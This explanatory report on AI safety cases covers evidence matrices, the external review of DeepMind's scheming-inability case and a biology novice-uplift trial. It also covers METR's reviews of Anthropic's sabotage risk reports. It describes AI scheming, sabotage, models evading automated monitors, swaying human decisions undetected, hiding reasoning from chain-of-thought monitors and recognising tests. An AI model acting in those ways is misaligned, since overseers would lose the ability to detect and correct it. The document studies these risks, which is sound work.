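Nobody can check row G1 without knowing what counts as severe harm. In another paper, DeepMind's researchers defined it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers set their own threshold, counting a single incident as severe if it causes more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

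They also had to work out what "the model" and "internal deployment" meant. They divided the system into eleven components, including the developer who sets the task, the memory, the safety monitors and the staff who respond to incidents. DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The safety case could be sound for a small research team but not for the whole company.

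Row G2 looked full because DeepMind had labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples". When the reviewers traced the label back to the text, they found a short paragraph arguing that companies have historically managed to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them. The reviewers considered this an intuitive analogy. The citations behind row G4 had a similar problem. One of the two works supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but not that it requires any particular minimum level. The other also discusses alignment failures that don't require situational awareness.

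The reviewers could not tell whether some of the evidence was missing or only unpublished. Engineers in other industries would expect a log of hazards, targets for reducing the risk and an estimate of the remaining risk. If DeepMind had such documents, it did not publish them with the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that companies with unpublished evidence say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers.

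### What the tests support

The reviewers judged separately whether the model did badly on the tests, whether the tests reflect the ability in question, and whether the model lacks that ability:

| Ability | The model did badly on the tests | The tests reflect the ability | The model lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top human-level stealth | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
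| Basic situational awareness | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the evidence, because they directly measure whether a model can conceal what it has done or avoid an automated monitor. A long strategic task was less informative, since a model that plans badly would also fail it. The appendices are inconsistent about the other two tests. One appendix treats them as weak evidence that the model lacks stealth capabilities, and another as weak evidence that it has them. The overall judgement would probably be the same either way, but a matrix with one row per test would have made the inconsistency visible.

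In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model has to notice that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail for reasons unrelated to awareness, such as giving up early or using software tools poorly. DeepMind had warned that its human baselines were few and noisy, and described its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

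DeepMind could still have used these results to claim, with reasonable support, that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably do the particular things the tests required. But it needed a claim about a system with tools, memory and human overseers, and the results only weakly confirm that claim.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also built three counter-cases, each against something the argument depends on. In all three, they argue that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion, which is easier to establish than that the model will cause severe harm. None of the three meets the strict definition, because that requires arguing that the model will cause severe harm.

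One counter-case raises six objections to the tests, and the reviewers hold that any one of them, if strong enough, would undermine DeepMind's claim. The model may have failed deliberately, the tests of situational awareness are narrow, and the stealth tests overlap. Tests of a system whose workings nobody understands cannot support very low rates of failure. The tests also record only what a model did, so they cannot distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it and does not act on it. Finally, DeepMind never argued that test results alone are enough for a claim this serious.

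A second counter-case challenges the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who reviews the model's work, how fast they can intervene or who can shut it down. People may also become less attentive as they trust a system more, and may not keep up with its output. The reviewers' strongest evidence comes from DeepMind's own stealth tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. This result comes from one test, but it is directly relevant to the assumption in row G3.

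The remaining counter-case is that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the company behind it. This objection would apply to nearly every AI safety case that consists of test results, so we learn little from it about Gemini 2.5 Pro in particular. But it suggests new rows for the matrix, such as "the tested version is the version that employees use", "the model cannot alter the software that tests it" and "somebody has the authority to stop a release".

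### Do the examples refute the premise?

The reviewers offer two main counter-examples to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, neither of which involved skilled deception. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

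Knight Capital shows that ordinary controls can fail badly, but the harm was not severe by the reviewers' definition, since the loss was less than half of their $1 billion threshold and they mention no deaths. CrowdStrike is a better example, because the reviewers put the cost at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. The headline of the article they cite gives an upper estimate, "up to £2.3bn", but even half of that would be more than $1 billion.

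Both incidents were accidents, but the top claim isn't limited to scheming, where a model deliberately works against its overseers. A defender could reply that the case is about scheming, which is what DeepMind's paper mostly discusses. However, the reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the claim's broad wording on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If they were right, the accidents count directly against the claim.

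The CrowdStrike incident therefore refutes the premise as written. It is weaker evidence against a narrower premise, that the oversight at Google DeepMind would stop deliberate sabotage by all but the most skilled employees. One company's failure does not establish that another's controls are just as weak, and an accident is only indirect evidence about deliberate acts. To support the narrower premise, DeepMind would need to describe its controls and show how they perform in realistic exercises. The reviewers would need examples of deliberate harm by people of ordinary skill to challenge it.

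### Judging the case fairly

The reviewers applied the standard for a decision to deploy a model, though they were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. DeepMind cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the document that describes the model and its tests, but described its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its later safety framework. A vague description of the deployment is an ordinary limitation in a research paper, but a serious fault if the company relied on the case to put the model into use.

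*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* praises the safety case's clear structure and its thoughtful tests, which DeepMind released for others to use. The reviewers also found DeepMind unusually open about its unresolved doubts, and attributed the gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind. They could list so many gaps because DeepMind had published its argument, and they worried that criticism might discourage companies from publishing. A company that releases only scores gives reviewers much less to criticise, but this doesn't make its model safer.

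Authors can go further and say that their case is not yet good enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written for AISI, outlines an argument about a model trained by debating another model. The argument requires evidence that, during training, the models were not avoiding certain strategies to keep the training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to get robust evidence of this, and that no strong argument was currently possible. A government institute can admit this more easily than a company with a product to sell.

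### Choosing what to do about a gap

The team can respond to a gap by gathering the missing evidence, narrowing the claim, adding a safeguard, accepting the doubt or withholding approval. Gathering evidence is the obvious choice when the test is feasible and the decision can wait. For rows G5 and G6, DeepMind could test the model together with the tools, memory and monitors that employees would use.

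Narrowing the claim takes less work. The reviewers suggested that DeepMind narrow its top claim to severe harm through scheming in a stated setting. This is legitimate if the model's use is equally narrow or if other claims cover the rest. The pharmacy could complete the row by deleting "and Spanish" from its dosage claim. But if it left the Spanish service running, customers would face the same danger as before, and the matrix would no longer show it because no claim would cover it.

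A safeguard can make up for evidence that nobody can get. For instance, DeepMind could say that its safety case holds only where specific oversight mechanisms are in place. Each safeguard then needs its own row in the matrix, because someone has to show that it works.

A defeater becomes a residual doubt only after someone has assessed the risk, told the decision-makers and obtained their agreement. That agreement should come from a named person with the authority to refuse, preferably not the person responsible for the release date. DeepMind called its defeaters important but still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed that the company considered the remaining risk acceptable, but they found no estimate of that risk and no reason for accepting it.

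Approval should wait when a highly critical claim has a gap that none of the other choices can address, even without proof that the system is dangerous. If the reviewers had worked more closely with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analysis before spending more time on it.

A team with many open defeaters also has to decide where to start. Barrett and colleagues rank them by how much each could reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it breaks the logic of the argument, how likely it is to turn out to be justified, and how much work it would take to resolve. Their panel of language models estimated that likelihood for eight defeaters to a case about cyberattacks. Seven of the estimates lay between 62% and 73%, so the order of those seven would depend almost entirely on the other three factors.

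### Recording the gap

The people who maintain the matrix later need to know the reasons for whatever the team decides. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-page form for each defeater. The form records the claim affected, the version, the date, who raised the doubt, what they assumed, how serious it is and what risk remains after any repair. The defeater's status can be open, mitigated or residual.

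One sample card describes a drone that must detect other aircraft. It combines radar, a camera and radio signals, and when these disagree, the drone may switch between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card lists radar clutter as one possible cause. The proposed repair keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This may reduce glare, but it does nothing about radar clutter and is not available on every drone. The card is still marked "open" and lists the remaining risk. In a matrix, the entry "camera limits added" might have looked like a solution.

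Gohar and colleagues demonstrate the form on two systems and leave user studies to future work, so it is unclear whether busy teams would fill it in properly. They found published defeaters that amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work", which no one can investigate. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors select or leave out doubts to make a case look stronger. A company could record 40 minor doubts, resolve 39 of them and omit a serious one that should have stopped the release. The number of resolved doubts is a poor measure of safety, so a reviewer should compare the company's list with her own.

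## A worked matrix on whether AI helps novices in the biology laboratory

Suppose a developer claims that access to AI models does not materially help novices carry out laboratory biology. Companies used to support claims like this with written tests on which their models did worse than experts, but by 2025 the models scored too well for that. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added precautions that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

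The claim needs evidence from people doing laboratory work. A written test cannot settle it, because a novice with good advice may still be clumsy at the bench. Enough laboratory evidence is public to fill in a real matrix.

### Splitting the claim

The claim needs several rows. A result for mid-2025 models may not hold for 2026 models, and one for a filtered model may not hold for an unfiltered one. Results may also differ between novices who have used AI for an afternoon and those who have used it for months. AI could also speed up a single task without helping anyone finish a long sequence of tasks.

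"Materially" needs a number. One possible threshold is a doubling of the share of novices who succeed, since twice as many people could then do the work. Another is a rise of 15 percentage points, which subject experts and practised forecasters predicted for the trial described below (from 12% to 27%). The forecast has the advantage of predating the results. The matrix has a row for each threshold because they differ widely when few people succeed. For example, a rise from 3% to 6% is a doubling but only three points.

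### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in the biology laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI.

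Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that together model a viral reverse genetics workflow, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials. Their main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

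This is good evidence by most of the checks a reviewer would make. Hong and colleagues registered their plan before the trial began, the graders did not know which group a sample came from, and the analysis includes the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. After the trial, but before learning who had been in which group, the team lowered the pass mark for one task to match what its own staff could achieve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

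The evidence is weaker on transfer because the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Half of them were also studying biological subjects, so they lacked laboratory experience more than knowledge of biology.

### What the null result excludes

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in completion (P = 0.759). This means that the data are compatible with AI making no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large difference. Like a test run without failures, a null result sets a limit on the effect, and the limit depends on how much data there is.

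To find the limit, one can start with a 95% interval for each group by itself. By Wilson's method, which suits small counts, these run from 2.0% to 12.6% with AI and from 2.8% to 14.5% without it. The observed difference is 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 percentage points. Newcombe's method combines the two intervals into one for the difference:

upper end = −1.4 + √((12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²) = 6.9

lower end = −1.4 − √((5.2 − 2.0)² + (14.5 − 6.6)²) = −9.9

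Hong and colleagues report the same interval. AI may have changed the completion rate by anything from a fall of almost ten points to a rise of almost seven. The 15-point rise the forecasters expected is well outside this range, so the trial is good evidence against it. But the range does include a rise of 6.9 points, which would slightly more than double the rate, from 6.6% to 13.5%. As a ratio, the result is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

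Five people in the internet group finished. For the same test to give a significant result, at least 13 in the AI group would have had to finish. If 12 had finished, more than double the rate without AI, the summary would still have read "no significant difference".

The researchers had planned for much higher rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rate they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A non-significant result therefore had a probability of about 0.64 if AI doubled the odds, and at least 0.95 if it had no effect. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5 in favor of no effect, which would move a reader who began with even odds to 60%. The exact counts are somewhat stronger evidence, because the AI group finished slightly behind, but they are still far from decisive.

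### How many participants it would take

To rule out a doubling, the whole interval for the ratio has to lie below 2. Suppose AI truly makes no difference and a share p of each group finishes. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2(1 − p) / (p × (ln 2)²)

where 1.96 corresponds to a 95% interval and 1.28 to a 90% chance that the trial succeeds in ruling out the doubling. For p = 0.066, this gives about 620 in each group, or 1,240 in total, eight times as many as took part. The total falls quickly if more people can finish:

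| Share who finish without AI | Source of the figure | Participants needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | Result of the trial | About 1,240 |
| 12% | Forecast by experts and practised forecasters | About 640 |
| 18.8% | The researchers' planning assumption | About 380 |
| 30% | An invented trial with more time | About 200 |

These totals are for a model that does not help at all. If AI really multiplied the completion rate by 1.4, and 6.6% finished without it, ruling out a doubling would take about 4,000 people, because a ratio of 1.4 is much harder to tell apart from 2 than a ratio of 1 is.

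### Single tasks

Success rates were higher with AI in four of the five tasks:

| Task | Difference with AI, in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory task | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture, a core task | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Second core task | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Third core task | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
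| Final task | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Cell culture is the clearest case. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it. A rate of 55.3% can't double, so only the 15-point threshold is useful here, and it lies inside the interval for the difference. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But excluding people after randomization can bias the comparison, and this was one of several results the researchers tested. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average, with an interval from one to eleven days. Six days out of eight weeks seems material, so this row counts weakly against the claim.

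AI also seems to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. For a typical task, they estimate that AI multiplies the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The separately calculated interval for the completion ratio has the same upper end by coincidence.) The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the probability that AI at least doubles the success rate is about 13%.

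The same model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, even though the observed ratio was below 1, because the model also uses data from the other tasks. This is reasonable if AI helps to a similar degree with each task, but the second core task gives some reason to doubt that it does.

### Why the models didn't help more

One explanation for the null result is that laboratory work needs hands-on skill that text cannot teach. If so, better models would produce much the same result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation.

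Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by the biosecurity group SecureBio in November 2026, give reasons to doubt that it is the whole story. With colleagues from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for the second core task. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials, of whom only 12 completed the task. Many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and then used them, so the low completion rate was weaker evidence of poor hands-on skill than it had seemed. Only 29 people made their last attempt with the right materials and method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

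Choosing the materials was a problem that a computer could solve, and the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues admit that the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been more capable than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, which is a reason to expect newer models to help more. For both reasons above, though, this finding does not measure how much more they would help.

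### The models of 2026

Searches up to November 2026 found no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The other evidence comes from different tasks or from developers' own judgements.

AI helps novices a lot on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and in some cases better than experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but calls the evidence from laboratory tasks mixed. The computer-based result would contradict the matrix's claim if the claim were about biology in general. But the claim is about laboratory work, so the result bears on it only with a warrant that connects success on computer-based tasks to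 success in the laboratory, and the 2025 trial weakens that warrant.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. It measures what the agents can do and involves no novices, so it also provides no direct evidence on whether AI helps novices.

Developers' statements about their 2026 models mostly concern the risk of misuse. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a system card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, and said that the model's powerful capabilities had determined how it released them. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the biology and cybersecurity abilities of models in this class posed "a substantial risk of uplift". It wrote that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gave "limited" help to people who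 could not otherwise develop weapons, but added that this was uncertain.

Anthropic's warning about this class of models is only indirect evidence against the claim, because it is a judgement that misuse is a substantial risk, not a measurement of what novices achieve in a laboratory. The statement about Sonnet 5 is more direct and mildly supports the claim, but it is a company's judgement of its own product and concerns weapons rather than laboratory work in general.

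The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a test in which novices wrote a plan for a dangerous biological project with help from either Reflection's model Beam or Kimi K3, another company's model. They did no laboratory work. Because the sample was small and contained a large outlier, Reflection wrote that it could "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". But a small sample is a reason to draw no conclusion, and this would be a strong claim even with a large sample. Comparing two models can show which helps more, but showing whether either helps requires a group without AI. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

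### Safeguards and training

Hong and colleagues gave participants models with the safety filters switched off, so the result for the full sequence already covers mid-2025 models without those filters. It may not cover models with their trained refusals removed, because switching off the filters leaves the refusals in place.

The configuration matters more for 2026 models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology tasks, so a trial of it would measure the model and its safeguards together. If Fable 5.1 did not help the novices, that would be little evidence about whether Mythos 5.1 would help them, or what they could do with Fable 5.1 if they got around the safeguards.

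Training could also matter a lot. According to Hindustan Times, novices using AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the 22% average of leading experts, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Newer models probably explain part of this difference, but novices also seem to miss much of the help a model could provide. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, although a photograph might have helped them see what had gone wrong.

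People who used AI more did not do significantly better at cell culture, and Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.71 to 2.73, which, as with the main result, is too wide to rule out a link. Participants also chose how much to use AI. Those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

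### The completed matrix

| Row | Claim | Required evidence | Current evidence | Missing evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Mid-2025 models did not raise the share of novices who complete the core sequence by 15 points. | A randomised laboratory trial with an interval wholly below 15 points | −9.9 to 6.9 points, from 153 novices | A repeat by another team | Supported |
| B2 | Mid-2025 models did not double that share. | A trial with an interval for the ratio wholly below 2 | 0.24 to 2.62 | About 1,240 novices, or fewer if more of them can finish | Open |
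| B3 | Mid-2025 models did not materially help with any single task. | Intervals below 15 points for every task, and no material saving of time | Cell culture about six days faster, other tasks unclear | A repeat that treats time as a main result | Weakly contradicted for cell culture, open for the rest |
| B4 | Models of 2026 do not double the share who complete the sequence. | A laboratory trial with named 2026 models | Computer-based tests, old transcripts and developers' judgements | Any laboratory trial (none found) | Open, with indirect evidence against |
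| B5 | The claim holds for models without safeguards. | A trial with filters off and refusals removed | Filters off in the 2025 trial, and Anthropic's warning about its 2026 models | A trial of a 2026 model without safeguards | Open |
| B6 | The claim holds for users with thorough training in AI. | A trial in which one group practises for weeks | Four hours of training, and an unclear effect of heavier use | A group with longer training | Open |

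The developer's original sentence is too broad for this evidence. The evidence does support the claim that, in mid-2025, compared with the internet alone, access to leading models without safety filters did not raise the share of briefly trained novices who completed this core sequence in eight weeks by more than about seven percentage points. The developer needs another argument to extend this claim to a model on sale today.

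A larger trial with four groups would change most rows of the matrix. One group would have only the internet, and another would have a mid-2025 model, if its developer still offers one. The other two would have a 2026 model without safeguards, with one group getting four hours of training and the other several weeks. The tasks could stay harmless. If more time allowed 30% of the internet group to finish, about 100 people per group would be enough to rule out a doubling of that rate if the model gives no help. A pilot should check the 30% figure first, because the last trial's pilot was far too optimistic. The researchers should also register progress through the steps as a main result, since it gives information about the many people who never finish.

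The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since most of the costs are fixed and adding another model is easy once the participants are there. It proposes about two trials a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. This schedule suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, but not one that lets anyone download the model, because it cannot take the model back.

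## Evidence checks by outside reviewers inside AI companies

Much of the biology matrix's evidence about 2026 models is a company's judgement of its own product, and outsiders cannot see what the company based it on. Since 2025, a few AI companies have let outside reviewers read internal documents, question employees and attack the systems that monitor their AI agents. METR has published a series of such reviews, most of them about Anthropic. It goes through a company's claims one at a time and asks what supports each, though it does not call any of its tables an evidence matrix.

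### What the reviewer saw and what the public can see

Row M3 of the matrix for Larch 2, an invented model, contains the claim that the company's security keeps outsiders from copying the model. A reviewer inside the company can read the full report from the testers hired to break in, check their logs and ask them how hard they tried. The company can't publish the report, because it describes every weak point they found. The matrix therefore needs two cells for current evidence, one for what the reviewer saw and one for what anyone can see, because a single cell would mislead some readers.

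The two cells can justify very different levels of confidence. Suppose the intruders would fail with a probability of 0.9 if the security is good and 0.1 if it is bad. The likelihood ratio is 9, and a reviewer who began with even odds ends at 90%. The public learns only that she endorses the claim. If a reader thinks there is one chance in four that she would have endorsed it whatever the report contained, the probabilities of an endorsement are

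if the claim is true: 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.925

if the claim is false: 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325

The reader's ratio is 0.925/0.325, or 2.8, and he ends at 74%. Better private evidence would help him only a little. Even a perfect test would raise his ratio only to 1/0.25, or 4, which takes him to 80%. A more independent reviewer would help more. If the reader thought the chance of an automatic endorsement was only one in 20, the original test would take him to 86%.

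### The assurance checklist

Reviewers cannot learn everything they need to know from tests. In 2025, METR evaluated the claim that OpenAI's GPT-5 would not cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, sabotaging its developer or escaping human control. METR could measure what the model did, but low scores would be weak evidence of safety if OpenAI had trained it to hide a dangerous ability. METR therefore used what it called an assurance checklist to ask OpenAI to confirm the assumptions behind METR's analysis. Relying partly on OpenAI's assurances, METR concluded that a catastrophe of this kind was unlikely.

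METR sent Anthropic a similar list of ten assumptions later that year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) prints the list without Anthropic's answers. One assumption is that the company had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another is that METR's access was good enough to draw out performance close to the best anyone had seen inside the company. Several concern the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. People can monitor a model by reading this text, but if the company penalises suspicious passages during training, the model may learn to leave them out without behaving any better.

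In a matrix, every row that depends on one of these assumptions should include it in the warrant and name the company as the source. METR also tried to check the answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, and got permission to interview people who had not yet read them. By publication, it had completed one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a very weak check. If one employee in five would recognize a wrong answer, a single interview would miss the error 80% of the time, and twelve independent interviews would miss it 7% of the time.

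Asking for details worked better than accepting the first answer. Anthropic initially said that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for more detail, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. An inaccurate first answer need not be a lie, because the person filling in a checklist may not know what happened in every training run.

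### Sixteen claims about sabotage

In its pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, from poisoning the training data of future models to distorting decisions in a major government. It supported the argument with three general claims about the models' abilities and goals.

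METR received the unredacted report on 20 August 2025 and published its review on 28 October. It also saw an internal review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not reached a higher level of autonomy. It rated 16 claims on the rigour of the analysis and on the adequacy of the information, and gave its own opinion of each claim separately. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with two. Four of the claims look like this when the evidence has two columns (the arrangement is not METR's own):

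| Claim | What METR saw | What the public can see | Gap | METR's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable at long, complex tasks. | Estimates of how much more computing power went into it than into earlier models | Test results, including METR's own measurements | METR could not verify the estimates. | Agrees |
| Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. | Checklist answers and further details about training | Test results and a revised account of the training | Which tasks count as complex, and whether simple bad intentions would appear in the text | Mostly agrees |
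| Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. | Samples from behavioural tests, and details of a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions | Results of the tests and of a pilot audit | Whether the model recognised the tests | Mostly agrees |
| Opus 4 adds little risk through targeted sabotage of safety research. | The unredacted argument | The published argument | How Anthropic judged the difficulty of the sabotage | Agrees |

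The gap in the second row matters for the third, because Opus 4 might have recognised the tests without showing it in its written reasoning. METR considered this a significant issue but thought it did not change the conclusion, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had caused no comparable trouble. That reasoning was sensible for Opus 4 but gets weaker as models become more capable, so the row's expiry trigger should be "a more capable model".

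METR also criticised evidence that looked relevant but wasn't. Anthropic had cited how easily users could trick Opus 4 as a sign that the model could not carry out complicated plans. METR saw hardly any connection between the two. In another case, auditors had found a hidden flaw that Anthropic had deliberately trained into a model. METR found the result unsurprising, because the flaw was broad and easy to trigger, and thought it taught little about subtler flaws.

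Anthropic had also asked METR to judge its redactions by their scope, why they were made, how they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and how much they mattered to any disagreement. The redactions were small, Anthropic had marked where each one occurred, and METR found them reasonable. Only two mattered to METR's assessment: the estimates of computing power and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic reviewed METR's text for confidential information before publication and changed nothing.

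The exchange between METR and Anthropic improved the risk report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had dealt with several of the issues by then. Readers who see only the final version may underestimate how much the review found.

### A conclusion without enough support

The May 2026 review went differently. Anthropic's February risk report claimed there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Much of the evidence came from a survey of how Anthropic's employees used the model.

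METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey was small, with coarse answer options and problematic wording, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had found that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. The argument was also flawed, because AI could greatly speed up research, and create much of the danger, long before it could do all of the work.

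METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The tests are stronger evidence than the lack of reports. The lack of reports is informative about fields in which thousands of customers use the model, but a company that had automated its own AI research might not announce it.

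METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the company's report. A matrix can record this verdict only if it separates the status of the claim from how well the report supports it. If one cell covers both, the entry has to be either "supported", which lets a poor argument pass, or "unsupported", which suggests that the model is dangerous.

A report can withhold a lot of evidence without redacting any text. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and the survey, none of which Anthropic published in full. METR did not review whether leaving this material out was appropriate. A redaction shows readers where something is missing, but a summary of unpublished data may not,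 so whoever builds the matrix has to mark the gap by leaving the public cell empty.

### Two versions of the August report

In August 2026, Anthropic published its next risk report. METR reviewed the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and the section on automated research on 5 November. For the second review, METR had a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data.

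In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

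Both versions can be true, but a reader of the public one would enter "below the limit" in a matrix, while a reader of the private one would enter "at the limit, and possibly over it". The public did get some warning, since the report also said that Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that the models score too close to the maximum for the tests to register further progress. Benzinga (2026) noted that Anthropic had lowered its confidence for this reason.

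METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger does. But if a threshold takes effect only when the company is convinced that a model has crossed it, uncertainty like METR's delays the precautions. A better acceptance criterion would require evidence that the model is still below the threshold, and treat an unclear result as if the model had crossed it.

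### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The review of the August report grew out of a larger project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the development of the next AI models. If each model helps to build a better one, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

METR's review of Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October, a little over 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at about two and a half full-time people. That comes to roughly six person-months, compared with four for the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case. According to a summary quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data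 on training methods and computing power, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to Brinsa, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it could study their scores but not repeat the tests.

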